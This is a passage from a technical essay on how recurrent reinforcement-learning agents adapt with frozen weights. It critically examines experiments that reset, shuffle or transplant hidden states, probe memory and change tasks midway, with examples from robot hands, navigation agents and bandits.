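| 11 (new world) | 4.95 s | 4.22 s |
| 30 | 4.22 s | 4.22 s |
| 31 (new world) | 4.95 s | 4.22 s |
| 50 | 4.22 s | 4.22 s |

When all runs are included, the times fall, jump at each change and fall again. OpenAI predicted this pattern for a policy that learns, but it appears here without any learning, because each new draw brings back the hard worlds and failures then remove them again.

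If we count only the runs that reach 50 flips, the set of runs stays the same throughout, and the times are flat between changes. The times still shift at one change, but they go down rather than up, because a run has to get through only ten flips in its first world but twenty in each later one. The jumps that Akkaya and colleagues measured, and the improvement after them, therefore cannot come from hard runs dropping out.

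Because of this restriction, however, the published times describe only runs in which nothing went badly wrong, and each kind of disturbance excludes a different set of runs. For example, a hand that loses an important joint at the start has 50 flips in which to fail and be excluded, while one that loses it after the 10th flip has only 40. This could account for a small part of the gap between the two broken-joint conditions.

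The failure rates cannot have the same protection, because a run that reaches 50 flips has not failed. In the made-up example, the policy fails on 5% of first flips and 2.8% of tenth flips, even though it learns nothing. If the experimenter resets its memory after the tenth flip, the policy is unaffected and fails on 2.6% of the next flips. If the experimenter draws a new world instead, the rate returns to 5%.

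So even a policy with no memory would fail more often after a change in dynamics than after a reset. Akkaya and colleagues explained this contrast differently. They thought the reset was harmless because the cube was already in a good position, and that the new dynamics had "surprised" the policy. They may be right, but the failure rates don't establish it. An experimenter could test this by changing the dynamics and resetting the hidden state at the same moment. If outdated memories cause the failures, the policy should fail less often than it does when only the dynamics change.

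Physical disturbance is another possibility, because the new draw can change the cube's size while the fingers are holding it, which could make any policy drop it.

### How much of the delay comes from lost knowledge?

The first flip of a run is slow partly because the policy's memory is empty and partly because the cube is in an awkward position. In the 2018 project, Andrychowicz and colleagues started each simulated run by placing the block on the palm in a random orientation and then moving the hand at random for 100 steps. The cube runs also began from random positions. So some of the early speed-up must come from getting a proper grip, which would happen even if the policy learned nothing about the physics.

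A reset empties the memory but leaves the cube in the grip the hand has already established. According to Akkaya and colleagues, this is why the jump after a reset is so much smaller than the initial delay. If so, the 1.6 seconds overstates how much the policy gains from learning about its environment. The jump after a reset is a better estimate, because the grip is good both before and after it. The missing experiment is the reverse one, which would return the cube to a random starting position but keep the hidden state. Any delay would then be due to the grip.

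The real hand provides a little more evidence, since it also seemed to drop the cube more often early in a run. Every run used the same hand and cube, so this is harder to explain by runs with difficult physics ending early, but the starting grip could still explain it. The team also had the impression that drops were more common after the hand had been stuck on a difficult rotation for a while. They suspected that the network had "forgotten" how the cube behaves in a flip after several seconds in which it barely moved. They didn't measure either effect.

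Even the jump after a reset may overstate how much knowledge of the physics was lost, because the hidden state also holds other information. The policy receives positions but no velocities, so it has to compare the current position with earlier ones to estimate how fast the cube is tipping. A reset deletes those earlier positions, along with any averaging over past readings that helps the network cope with noise. The policy's estimate of the cube's motion may therefore be wrong for a moment, even if the reset deleted only information that the policy can recover within a few frames.

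The result from 2018 counts against this explanation, but not decisively. That policy didn't receive velocities either, yet without randomised physics the version with no memory did as well as the LSTM. So a policy can turn a block well without remembering its earlier positions. However, those simulations also had no noise in the observations. And a network that has learned to rely on motion estimates may do worse without them, even if another network never needed them.

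Timing could help separate the two kinds of loss, since they should last for different lengths of time. The network can rebuild a motion estimate from a few observations, in a fraction of a second. Learning the cube's size takes up to about five seconds, judging by the probes described below. Each flip takes about four seconds, so measuring whole flips is too coarse. An experimenter would need to look at the policy's movements within the first flip after the reset.

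The hidden state also records what the hand is doing. When Akkaya and colleagues sorted the LSTM's units by their activity over a two-minute run, they found groups that were active during particular skills, such as flipping the cube back towards the palm. From the most active group alone, they could tell whether the hand was about to flip the cube or rotate its top. A reset wipes this record too, although the loss may be small here because each reset came just after a completed flip. A blank hidden state mid-task may also be outside the network's training distribution, a problem covered under "What does resetting, shuffling or replacing the hidden state show?".

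The same caution applies to newer robot hands. *DeXtreme* (2022) also used an LSTM policy that did not receive joint velocities. *DexFormer* (2026) replaced the recurrent network with a transformer that conditions on the history, and compared it with LSTM and GRU policies (a GRU is a simpler recurrent network than an LSTM). The closest equivalent to resetting such a transformer's memory is deleting the earlier observations from its input, which would again remove evidence about both motion and physics.

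### Reading the physics from the hidden state

To see whether the network stored information about its environment, Akkaya and colleagues trained probes on its hidden state. Each probe was a small network with one layer of 64 units. It took the sum of the LSTM's hidden vector and cell vector and predicted whether a given environment parameter was above or below average. They trained probes on data from the 1st, 30th, 60th and 120th time steps, the last one 9.6 seconds into the run, and tested them in simulations with newly drawn parameters.

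At the first step, the probes did little better than guessing. Their accuracy then rose quickly, exceeding 80% for the cube's size but reaching only 50–60% for its mass, where 50% is chance. In 2018, Andrychowicz and colleagues could similarly tell from the hidden state after five seconds whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases.

A more detailed probe divided the range of sizes into eight equal bins. A blind guess among them has an entropy of 3 bits. The probe's uncertainty fell by about 0.9 bits within five seconds and levelled off at about 2 bits, equivalent to a guess among four bins. Akkaya and colleagues took this as a sign that the policy stores only as much information as it needs to act well. Noise in the readings might impose a similar limit.

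They gave a similar explanation for the difference between size and mass. A larger cube makes rotations harder, but a heavier one has little effect on them. The policy for turning a plain block stored more about mass. It tosses the block around, so it has to use the right amount of force.

But size may also be easier to see. When a fingertip touches the cube, its distance from the cube's centre depends on the cube's size, and the policy receives both positions. A probe could therefore pick up the size from a trace of the latest observation, even if the network had accumulated nothing from earlier steps. The low accuracy at the first step doesn't rule this out, because the fingers may not yet be where they reveal the size. Training the same probe directly on the current observation would settle the question, because only accuracy above that baseline would have to come from memory.

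Akkaya and colleagues also compared probes across training stages, this time for the block-turning policies. After 4.8 seconds, the accuracy for block size was as follows:

| Range of physics in training | Training time | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.64 days | 0.68 |
| Medium | 4.37 days | 0.75 |
| Large | 13.76 days | 0.79 |
| Extra large | Longer, at larger scale | 0.83 |

All four policies had the same kind of memory, so the improvement from 0.68 to 0.83 must come from training, not from the way even a random network records its inputs. It is less clear whether diversity was the cause, which is what Akkaya and colleagues believed. The first three policies are snapshots of a single training run in which the range of physics widened over time, so a policy trained for 14 days on a narrow range might have done just as well.

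Probe results like these don't show whether the policy uses the information it stores. Wiping the hidden state slows the hand down, but this erases everything at once, so it doesn't show whether losing the cube size caused the delay. To test that, an experimenter would have to change only the stored size and check whether the fingers move as they would for a cube of the new size.

### Was reward among the inputs?

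During training, the policy earned reward for bringing the cube closer to its goal, with an extra 5 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 20 for dropping the cube. These rewards determined how the weights changed, but the policy never received them as inputs, even during training.

Changing only the past rewards would not change the network's inputs, so the network cannot be conditioning on them, and no experiment is needed to show this. The Rubik's cube study is evidence only of adaptation to dynamics.

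The policy's inputs still indicated how well it was doing. They included the remaining difference between the cube and the goal, and the reward at each step was the amount by which that difference had shrunk, so two successive observations contained a noisy version of the reward. A new goal also appeared whenever the hand reached the old one. The network may have learned from these signs of success, or it may equally have inferred the physics from how the cube moved under its fingers, without using them.

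Unlike agent R in the two-armed task, the hand could recover from a reset without learning from its successes, so its recovery is compatible with both explanations. Inverting the inputs that indicate success, as with R's reward input, would not show which is right. The policy also uses those inputs to decide how to turn the cube, so it would turn the cube the wrong way whether or not it learned from its past results.

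## What does resetting, shuffling or replacing the hidden state show?

When OpenAI reset its robot hand's memory, the network lost everything in its hidden state, including information unrelated to the cube's physics. Other procedures remove less information or replace true information with false. The meaning of a drop in score depends on what information the agent can still use.

### The procedures

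Each procedure changes h(t) while the agent is acting and leaves the weights alone.

| Procedure | What the agent loses | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Reset to the start value | Everything stored since the episode began | The current input, and whatever it has changed in the environment |
| Zeroing | The same | The same, but a state of zeros may be new to the network if its start value is not zero |
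| Added noise | Some precision, depending on the amount of noise | Most of its memory |
| Reset at every step | Everything except the current input | The current input |
| Truncated memory (state rebuilt from the last k inputs) | Everything older than k steps | The last k inputs |
| Shuffling states across time | The match between the state and the moment | Information that stays true all episode |
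| Same-task transplant | The record of its own episode | Correct task information, gathered in another episode |
| Different-task transplant | Correct task information | A normal memory, but of the wrong task |

To shuffle hidden states, the experimenter first records an episode, because an agent cannot use states it has not reached yet. The experimenter then runs the same task again and supplies the recorded states in random order. Task parameters stay fixed during an episode, so once the agent has worked them out, every later state should contain them. But an estimate of speed or a plan for the next move goes out of date within moments. Shuffling only the later states therefore disrupts the short-lived information while keeping the task information intact.

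If an experimenter shuffled all of agent R's states in the two-armed task, along with its previous-action and previous-reward inputs, R would still average 9.5. R's state identifies the paying arm on nine of its ten pulls and R guesses on the other, so the shuffle changes only which pull is the guess. On the robot hand, the same shuffle should ruin any estimate of how fast the cube is tipping but preserve any estimate of its size. If shuffling slowed the hand as much as the reset did, lost motion estimates could explain the whole delay.

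Several practical mistakes can ruin these experiments. One is to change only half of an LSTM's memory. Call the hidden vector v and the cell vector c. At each step the network computes

c(t+1) = F × c(t) + I × g

v(t+1) = O × tanh(c(t+1))

where F, I and O are gates with values between 0 and 1, g is new content, and all four depend on the current input and v(t). If an experimenter zeroes v and forgets c, the gates are wrong for one step, but the cell vector survives and the network rebuilds v from it. The agent recovers almost at once, and the experimenter may conclude that it didn't need its memory.

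Zeroing the hidden state does not always return a network to the beginning of an episode, because some networks learn their start value during training. The network also still receives the previous action and reward after a reset unless the experimenter blanks them, and in the two-armed task these inputs were enough to hide the effect of R's reset completely.

### Damage or lost information?

Resetting the hidden state in the middle of an episode can also lower the score even if no useful information is lost. In training, the start-of-episode state always came with a start-of-episode observation, but the reset pairs it with a much later one. Each occurred in training, but possibly never together, and the network can produce poor outputs for combinations it wasn't trained on.

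Truncated memory raises the same difficulty. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) truncated the memory of blind LSTM agents that moved through simulated copies of real houses. The agents received the goal's coordinates and their own position and heading relative to the start, but nothing about walls or furniture. They could move forward 25 centimetres, turn by 10 degrees or stop. In houses that were new to them, they reached the goal 95.1% of the time. The layout was a hidden task parameter, which an agent could discover only by bumping into things. The agents had no reward input, so they couldn't learn anything about a house from past rewards.

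To measure how far back the agents' memory reached, Wijmans's group rebuilt the hidden state from zero at every step, using only the last k observations. With k = 1, the agents almost never reached the goal. Performance kept improving until k reached about a thousand steps, over which an agent travelled 89 metres on average.

The failure at k = 1 proves little by itself. The agents had no collision sensor, so they could notice a collision only by comparing their latest position with an earlier one, which takes a memory of at least two steps. The slow improvement at larger k is more informative, but a state built from only 50 steps may be unlike any that the network normally has deep inside a house. Wijmans and colleagues partly dealt with this by training new agents under a fixed memory limit. Even with a limit of 256 steps, the longest they managed to train, these agents did worse than agents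 with unlimited memory. Unfamiliar states cannot explain that gap, because these agents had trained under the limit, but the limit may have made training harder.

Some agents are given zeroed hidden states during ordinary training. Many systems store past experience and train on short sequences cut from the middle of episodes, so the learner needs a hidden state to start each sequence from. *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2019) studied one problem with stored states, which is that they go stale as the weights that produced them change. *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* (2019) describes a related agent that starts each sequence from zero and uses "burn-in", which means running the network through the opening steps to build up a state and updating the weights only on later steps.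 Using stored states instead brought no improvement.

This kind of training exposes an agent to states rebuilt from zero in mid-episode, so the damage explanation is weaker. It still applies to the first few steps after a reset, because burn-in leaves those steps out of the weight updates. An experimenter should therefore measure the score both during and after those steps. This training also does little to teach a network to use information from further back than the length of its training sequences, so a small drop after a reset may reflect the training method more than the task.

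Resetting the hidden state between attempts is less likely to cause damage than resetting it in the middle of one. The first observation of a new attempt looks much like the first observation of an episode, when the agent's state is normally blank. The maze agents of Li and colleagues may have trained on such resets, because the pseudocode zeroes the hidden state whenever an attempt times out, although Li and colleagues write that the agent keeps it.

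### Matched transplants

A better way to separate damage from lost information is to compare two transplants. The experimenter pauses the agent and replaces its hidden state with one from a donor episode. In one condition, the donor faced the same task parameters, and in the other it faced different ones. Both donors are at the same time step and have the same current observation as the recipient. Both transplants disrupt the agent, but only one gives it wrong information about the task. If J is the expected return,

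cost of the disruption = J(intact) − J(same task)

cost of wrong task information = J(same task) − J(different task)

If the donor had the same paying arm, R, C, V and F lose no points when memory and inputs are transplanted after the fifth pull. If the donor had the other paying arm, R loses 1 point and C, which remembers the lamp, loses 5, while V and F still lose none.

Matching the current observation is hard because it includes the agent's last action and reward. In the two-armed task, an observation showing that the left arm just gave a reward of 1 can't come from an episode in which only the right arm gives a reward, so there is no donor from a different task.

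The bandit with reward probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 avoids this problem but has a worse one. Suppose the agent plays perfectly by keeping a count of outcomes that favour the left arm minus outcomes that favour the right. Suppose also that the left arm is better, and the agent has just pulled it and won. A matching donor from an episode where the right arm is better must also have just pulled left and won. But a perfect player pulls left only if its count is zero or higher, so before the win every matching donor's count was either zero or wrongly favoured the left. After the transplant and the win, the agent will pull left again, as it would have done anyway. The test finds no effect on the next pull, even though the agent relies completely on its count.

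To fix this, the experimenter can impose the same seven pulls on every episode, three on each arm and then one on the left, and keep the episodes in which the seventh pull wins. The agent's last action then doesn't reflect its beliefs. The transplanted state carries the first six outcomes, the current input adds the seventh, and the agent chooses the eighth pull freely. When the left arm is better in the recipient's episode, the agent pulls it 96% of the time with a same-task donor and 17% of the time with a different-task donor. Resetting the state at the same point would have hidden this dependence, because a perfect player that knows only of one win on the left will always pull left.

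*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) tested a language model that works through intermediate steps as internal activations instead of words. The model had to process three inputs in order, keeping a running result. The experimenters paired prompts that had the same third input but different running results after the second, so their answers differed. They then copied the activations at a single step from one prompt to the other.

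| Where the swap took place | Answer changed from A's | Answer became B's |
|---|---|---|
| Marker that opens the internal reasoning | 98.7% | 90.1% |
| First internal step | 97.5% | 80.1% |
| Second internal step | 91.0% | 71.5% |

Damage alone could change A's answer, but it would rarely produce B's, so the last column is much stronger evidence that the model used the running result. In the remaining 9% to 20% of cases, the answer changed to one that was right for neither prompt, as we would expect from damage. Counting every change as a sign of lost information would have overstated the effect.

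The same measure works for a navigating agent. After replacing the agent's hidden state with one from a donor episode that had a different goal, the experimenter can count how often the agent goes to the donor's goal, as well as how often it misses its own. A confused agent might wander anywhere, but an agent should keep going to the donor's goal only if it is acting on the donor's memory.

In the language model, the effect had almost vanished by the fifth internal step, where only 0.5% of answers changed to B's. By then, those activations no longer carried the running result to the answer. An experimenter who tested only the late steps would have missed the effect.

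Transformers are especially prone to such false negatives. Replacing the activations at one position may not change a transformer agent's behaviour, because the agent can still read its history from earlier positions. In a recurrent agent, the hidden state is the only internal route from the past to the next action. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) tests whether a network relies on earlier positions by copying the hidden state from one sequence into another. The network's later outputs should change to suit the source sequence if its state summarises its past, and stay the same if it gets the information from earlier positions.

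Matched transplants don't show where the task information came from, since C responds to them without ever using a reward. Two donors with the same current observation may also differ in more than their task. If the goal is nearby in one maze and far away in another, donors from the two mazes will have explored for different amounts of time, and their states may differ in confidence or in what the agent was about to do. The experimenter can match donors on these too, but every extra condition leaves fewer donors.

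The two conditions also stop being equally disruptive after the first few steps. New observations agree with the agent's memory after a same-task transplant but soon contradict it after a different-task transplant. In a deterministic task, the network may never have encountered such a contradiction. The agent's first actions after the transplant are therefore the cleanest evidence.

### Transplants in trained agents

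Wijmans's group also transferred memory between blind agents. One agent walked from a starting point to a target. A second agent of the same design then attempted the same trip, with the first agent's final hidden and cell vectors as its initial memory, and took much more direct paths. Path efficiency, which compares the route with the shortest possible one and counts failures as zero, was 62.9% for the first agent and 85.0% for the second. The transferred memory helped just as much when the second agent walked the route in reverse.

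Two control conditions show how much of this gain came from the memory. In one, the second agent started with an empty memory. In the other, it started with the memory of an untrained network that the experimenters had led along the first agent's path. The untrained network's memory was no better than an empty one, and the second agent scored 13 percentage points higher with the trained agent's memory than with either. The controls therefore scored about 72%, well above the first agent's 62.9%, so about nine points of the 22-point gain must have another cause, perhaps the second agent's separate training.

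The second agent had learned in training to use inherited memories, so damage from unfamiliar states isn't a concern. But that training also means the experiment, like a probe, shows only that the first agent's memory contains a usable record of the house, not that the first agent would use it. None of the three conditions used a memory from a different house, so they don't show how much of the benefit depended on knowing this particular layout.

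Li's group recorded an agent's hidden state and later put it back into the same agent. Their agents explored mazes on a ten-by-ten grid and could see only the nine squares around themselves. An agent that started with a blank memory typically needed about 250 steps to settle on a good route. When it started with a hidden state recorded after it had settled, it typically needed about 50.

They then randomised parts of the transplanted state. They used canonical correlation analysis to find the directions in hidden-state space that correlated most strongly with the shape of the agent's route. When they kept only these directions and replaced the rest with random noise, the agent still needed about 50 steps. When they randomised only these directions, it again needed about 250.

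The agent coped with noise in most of its hidden state as long as the part related to the route was intact, which is good evidence that not every unfamiliar state would have harmed it. The two kinds of damage may still have differed in size, because equal amounts of noise along the chosen directions need not move the network's original activations equally far. None of the four conditions used a state from another maze. Such a state might have helped a little just by making the agent behave as though it had finished exploring. If the agent had instead followed the other maze's route into a wall, that would have shown directly that it was using the recorded layout.

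The maze agents' only inputs were the nine squares and their previous hidden state, so, like the blind walkers, they had no reward input. The clearest transplant results therefore come from agents that could not condition on past rewards.

### Training an agent to do without its memory

An agent trained with resets from the beginning does not have the problem of unfamiliar states. Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, compared an ordinary agent, trained by Duan's method, with one whose memory they wiped after every attempt during training. To compensate, from the second attempt on, they gave the wiped agent the identity of its task at every time step. They called the ordinary agent RL² and the wiped one RL¹, because RL¹ could not run a learning algorithm across attempts.

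They reasoned that if the two agents perform equally well, the ordinary agent must be remembering from one attempt to the next which task it is in, which RL¹ is told from outside. In that case, the ordinary agent's hidden state acts as a belief state.

They tested this in two environments. The first was the two-armed task that R plays, but without a lamp and with each of the ten pulls counting as an attempt. The second was a corridor with a goal worth 10 at either the left or the right end. The agent had two attempts and received its location and latest reward.

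| Environment | Ordinary agent | Memory wiped, task shown |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit, total reward over ten pulls | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Corridor, average steps to the goal | 15.5 | 15.5 |

The agents also behaved alike. In the bandit, both chose an arm at random and then stayed with the one that gave a reward. In the corridor, both searched on the first attempt and went straight to the goal on the second. The averages cover 20 training runs.

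The result supports the belief-state reading because it limits what the ordinary agent needs to remember. Its hidden state could have carried other information across attempts, such as its path or a count of its steps. RL¹ had only the name of the task and scored no worse, so knowing the task is enough to reach these scores. Alver and Precup also cite another group's experiment, in which giving an ordinary agent the output of a separate belief network did not change its final behaviour. They would expect this if the agent was already computing its own belief.

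But equal scores don't prove that the two agents work the same way. In the bandit task, the ordinary agent received its previous action and reward as inputs. The reset of R showed that these are enough to identify the arm that gives the reward. A network that ignored its hidden state could repeat its last action after a reward of 1, switch after a reward of 0 and score 9.5, so the bandit score doesn't show that the hidden state contained a belief.

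The corridor may have the same weakness. An agent could keep walking the way it last walked and turn round only at an end without a goal. When it reached the goal and returned to the start, its previous action would still point towards that goal. If the previous-action input carried over between attempts in the corridor, as it must have done in the bandit, a policy without memory could search on the first attempt and walk straight to the goal on the second. To rule this out, an experimenter could blank those two inputs at the start of the second attempt and see whether the ordinary agent still went the right way.

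Each environment also has only two deterministic tasks, so the belief starts at 50:50 and becomes certain after one informative outcome. The experiments therefore can't show whether a hidden state represents degrees of confidence or weighs conflicting evidence as Bayes' rule requires.

In noisier tasks, the comparison between the two agents would need to change. With ten pulls on arms that give a reward with probability 0.75 and 0.25, an agent that learns which arm is better after the first pull averages 7.25 rewards. An ideal observer that must infer this from its rewards averages about 6.65. The two agents would therefore no longer tie, even if the ordinary agent's memory were a perfect belief state. A fairer version of RL¹ would receive the ideal observer's current belief instead of the true answer.

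The experimenters also did not alter the ordinary agent's memory in these comparisons. RL¹ was a separate network, trained differently. Its score shows what information is enough for good performance, but not what the ordinary agent would do if it lost that information halfway through an episode.

### What a quick recovery means

An agent that soon returns to its old behaviour after a disturbance may not have worked out the task again, given the closed loops that Li and colleagues found. A settled agent's hidden state went round its loop about once per attempt, even though nobody reset its memory between attempts. The loops appeared in three kinds of recurrent network (simple recurrent networks, GRUs and the newer Mamba), which the team trained with two quite different algorithms.

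To measure how stable these loops were, they ran pairs of simulations that differed at first by a tiny disturbance, and tracked the distance δ between them:

λ = average of log [ δ(t+1) / δ(t) ]

A negative λ means that the two runs converge. Over 1,000 steps, λ was consistently negative for trained agents and positive for untrained networks.

A settled agent's observations repeat because the environment restarts after every attempt, and these regular inputs drive its hidden state round the same loop. Suppose that, for any given input, one update of the network shrinks the distance between two hidden states by at least a factor q, with q below 1. Then two copies of the network that receive the same inputs satisfy

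‖h(t) − h′(t)‖ ≤ qᵗ ‖h(0) − h′(0)‖

If q is 0.9, less than 1% of the original difference remains after 50 steps. The disturbed copy's inputs and dynamics bring it back, so its recovery doesn't require any new inference about the task.

Li's group also added random noise to the hidden state of settled agents. In the mazes and most of the games, the state quickly returned to its loop. It took much longer in *Bossfight* and *Bigfish*, where enemies, projectiles or fish keep moving regardless of what the player does. The agent has to react to them, so its observations repeat less regularly.

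The hidden state may not recover from a larger disturbance. Li's group started a network from 100,000 random hidden states and repeatedly fed it the same recorded series of observations. Most of these states settled into stable loops, but the resulting actions usually could not have produced those observations. Only a few separate clusters of states led to the right actions. The same inputs can therefore sustain different loops, depending on the starting state. An agent that recovers from a little noise might still stay on the wrong course after its state is replaced, at least until its observations change.

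When an agent recovers quickly, its hidden state may have returned to a stable loop, with the task information briefly displaced but never lost. The agent may instead have inferred the task again. Or its memory may have had little influence on its actions, so there was little to recover. V, which follows a lamp that stays lit, is an extreme case of the last possibility.

If a large, realistic change to the hidden state, such as replacing it with one from a different task, hardly alters the agent's immediate action probabilities, the policy is using little from memory at that point. If the probabilities do change, the experimenter can vary how much the later inputs reveal about the task. An agent that is working out the task again should recover more slowly when those inputs reveal less, but an agent drawn back to a loop need not.

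The bandit gives exact predictions for this. After a complete reset, an ideal observer needs one pull to become 90% sure which arm is better if the arms give rewards with probability 0.9 and 0.1, and an average of 3.2 pulls if the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. The experimenter can also supply evidence that cancels out, such as one win and one loss on the same arm, which leaves an ideal observer as undecided as it was just after the reset. If the agent still goes back to its old arm, either the reset missed part of its memory or something other than those rewards brought it back.

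## What does changing the task partway through an episode show?

Changing the task partway through an episode makes the information an agent has stored about it wrong, whereas a reset deletes that information. An agent that learns from its rewards should detect the mismatch and change its behaviour. Recovery is still an imperfect test of learning, because some agents recover without using their rewards and others use every reward but fail to recover.

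### The procedure

The experimenter changes the task partway through many episodes and averages the rewards that follow. This gives a recovery curve a(k), the mean reward on the k-th step after the change. It needs two other curves for comparison:

- u(k), the mean reward at the same point of an episode that kept the old parameters;
- f(k), the mean reward on step k of an episode that had the new parameters from the start.

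The first shows what the agent would have earned without the change. The second shows how fast it learns the new task when it has no outdated information, and how well it can ever do. A robot hand with a broken joint may never match an intact one, so we should judge its recovery against f. The gap between f and a measures the harm done by the old memory:

cost of outdated information = Σₖ [f(k) − a(k)]

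If the rewarded arm changes after agent R's fifth pull, R earns 0 on the next pull and 1 on each pull after that. In a fresh episode, R averages 0.5 on the first pull and then earns 1 on each pull, so on average it earns 0.5 less after the change than in a fresh episode. Agent C, which remembers where the lamp was at the start, earns nothing after the change but would earn 1 per pull in a fresh episode, so its shortfall grows by 1 with every pull.

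In physical tasks, a fresh episode differs from a continuing one in more than memory, because a robot that is already running has a head start over one standing still. With a simulator, the experimenter can begin the comparison episode from the robot's position at the moment of the change, with a blank hidden state. This combines a task change with a reset, so it again risks harming performance by blanking the hidden state mid-task.

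### Rewards, dynamics and cues

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026), a survey of agents that adapt with frozen weights, classifies changes by what changes, how it unfolds and how much of it the agent can observe. A change in rewards alters what feedback means, while a change in dynamics alters the results of actions. Either may come with or without a visible signal.

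The belief update shows why this matters. It weights each candidate ψ by a probability that splits into two factors:

P(r, x′ | x, a, ψ) = P(x′ | x, a, ψ) × P(r | x, a, x′, ψ)

If only the dynamics change, the first factor contains the evidence of the change, and the agent can recover by observing the effects of its actions. The robot hand coped with new physics this way, without receiving reward as an input. If only the rewards change, the first factor is the same for every ψ and cancels, so the agent can detect the change only from its rewards. This doesn't apply to moving the target in a maze if the agent can see the target.

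A visible cue can spoil a change in rewards too. Take the two-armed task with certain payoffs, and add an agent B that follows the lamp until a pull pays nothing, then ignores the lamp and plays like R. In an undisturbed episode, B and V both earn 10. These are their scores, with those of R and C, when the experimenter moves the paying arm, the lamp or both after the fifth pull:

| Agent | Arm moves, lamp stays | Lamp moves, arm stays | Both move |
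|---|---|---|---|
| R (learns from reward) | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| C (remembers the first lamp) | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| V (follows the current lamp) | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| B (follows the lamp until it fails) | 9 | 9 | 10 |

When the lamp and the rewarded arm both move, V and B each score a perfect 10, although only B can use its rewards, because the lamp shows the correct arm before either agent needs a reward. When the lamp points to the wrong arm, B loses one pull and corrects itself, while V keeps losing. Testing whether an agent uses rewards therefore needs a cue that conflicts with them.

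If the lamp was always right in training, the agent never met this conflict there, and nothing in the training favoured B over V. The experimenter can avoid this by training with a lamp that is right in, say, nine episodes out of ten, so that the agent sees the conflict during training. Suppose the better arm gives a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. The lamp then adds ln 9 (about 2.2) to the log-odds that the arm it marks is the better one, and each loss on that arm subtracts ln 4 (about 1.4). An ideal observer should therefore stay with the marked arm after one loss and switch after two, and the experimenter can test the agent against that prediction.

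### A rational agent can be slow to change

Suppose an ideal observer faces those two arms without the lamp and assumes that the better arm never changes. Each success on its chosen arm adds ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 to the log-odds that this arm is better, and each failure subtracts ln 4. After eight successes and two failures, the log-odds are 6 ln 4, or odds of 4,096 to 1 that the chosen arm is better.

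Now the experimenter swaps the arms. The chosen arm pays with probability 0.2, so the lead changes on average by

0.2 ln 4 − 0.8 ln 4 = −0.6 ln 4

per pull. Returning to even odds takes 6 / 0.6 = 10 pulls on average. It can't take fewer than six, and it takes exactly six only if all six fail, which happens 26% of the time. The table gives the probability that the agent pulls the better arm, assuming that it tosses a coin at even odds:

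| Pull after the swap | No swap | New parameters from the start | Swap after ten pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| 10 | 100% | 98% | 44% |
| 15 | 100% | 99% | 78% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 93% |

Over the first ten pulls after the swap, the agent earns about 2.7. It would have earned 7.2 in a fresh episode and 8.0 without the swap. The agent follows Bayes' rule exactly. It loses reward because it assumes that the arms are fixed, which was true in every episode it was built for.

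The delay also grows with the number of pulls before the swap. After N pulls on the better arm, the lead averages 0.6N ln 4. It shrinks at the same rate after a swap, so the agent needs about N more pulls to become undecided. If the experimenter swaps the arms halfway through a 100-pull episode, the agent becomes undecided at about the end of the episode, and its score would hardly recover even though every reward had changed its belief.

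The problem is worse when rewards are deterministic. One success proves that the chosen arm is the rewarded one, so a later failure on it has probability zero under every hypothesis the agent holds. Bayes' rule then gives zero divided by zero, so the theory doesn't determine what the agent should do. R switches arms after the failure, while R-once, the variant that never revises its first conclusion, stays and gets no more reward. Both score 9.5 in the unchanged task, which is optimal, so training on that task doesn't favor either one. R-once still conditions on reward, as R does, because its first outcome determines every later choice.

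Failure to recover therefore does not refute reward-conditioning. The experimenter can learn more by varying the time of the swap. An ideal observer that assumes fixed arms should recover sooner after an early swap, when its lead is small, whereas C should never recover.

Conversely, a quick recovery can mislead, because speed of recovery is a poor measure of how much an agent has learned from its history. An agent that repeats its action after a win and switches after a loss needs to remember only the previous action and reward. With these two arms, it picks the better one 80% of the time, and after a swap it is back at 80% by the second pull. It recovers much faster than the ideal observer because it remembers much less.

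Averaging over episodes can also hide whether an agent switches arms abruptly or gradually. The ideal observer drops its old arm abruptly, but at different times in different episodes, so its average climbs smoothly from 0% to 93%. An agent that shifts its probabilities a little after each reward could produce a similar average. Plotting single episodes, or the distribution of switching times, would distinguish the two.

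### Agents that trained on changing tasks

An agent that expects changes should hold its beliefs less firmly. Suppose the arms swap with probability h before each pull. After updating its belief p in the favoured arm, an ideal observer has to allow for a swap:

p′ = (1 − h)p + h(1 − p)

However many times in a row the agent wins, p′ can't exceed 1 − h. With h at 2.5% and the same 0.8/0.2 arms, its confidence levels off at about 97%, and three losses in a row are always enough to make it switch. After a real swap, the next three pulls all lose about half the time. The agent will also occasionally switch when no swap has happened, because three pulls of the good arm have a 1 in 125 chance of all losing.

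In 2016, Wang and colleagues trained recurrent agents on bandits of this kind. The payout probabilities of the two arms always summed to 1, and they changed during the episode, slowly in some episodes and quickly in others. Only the rewards could tell the agent which kind of episode it was in. With frozen weights, the network lost less reward than UCB, than Thompson sampling with one assumed rate of change, and than the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a classic model from animal psychology. That rule keeps an estimate V of an arm's payout and moves it towards each new reward r:

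V ← V + α(r − V)

The learning rate α sets how quickly old rewards lose their influence. If an arm's payout probability falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the average estimate drops halfway to the new probability after one pull at α = 0.5, but only after about seven at α = 0.1. The best single α across all episodes was 0.5.

The group then fitted the rule to the network's own choices in blocks of ten episodes. The fitted learning rate was higher in the volatile blocks, and a model with a separate rate for each block described the choices better than one with a single rate. When they applied the same analysis to choices generated with a fixed rate, they correctly found no difference.

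As in the fixed bandits, an agent needs rewards to score above chance. An agent that switches after every loss would do so without a hidden state, but its fitted learning rate would be 1 in every block. An agent has to compare outcomes over a longer stretch to respond differently to calm and volatile episodes, so the varying learning rate is better evidence that the hidden state carries information from past rewards.

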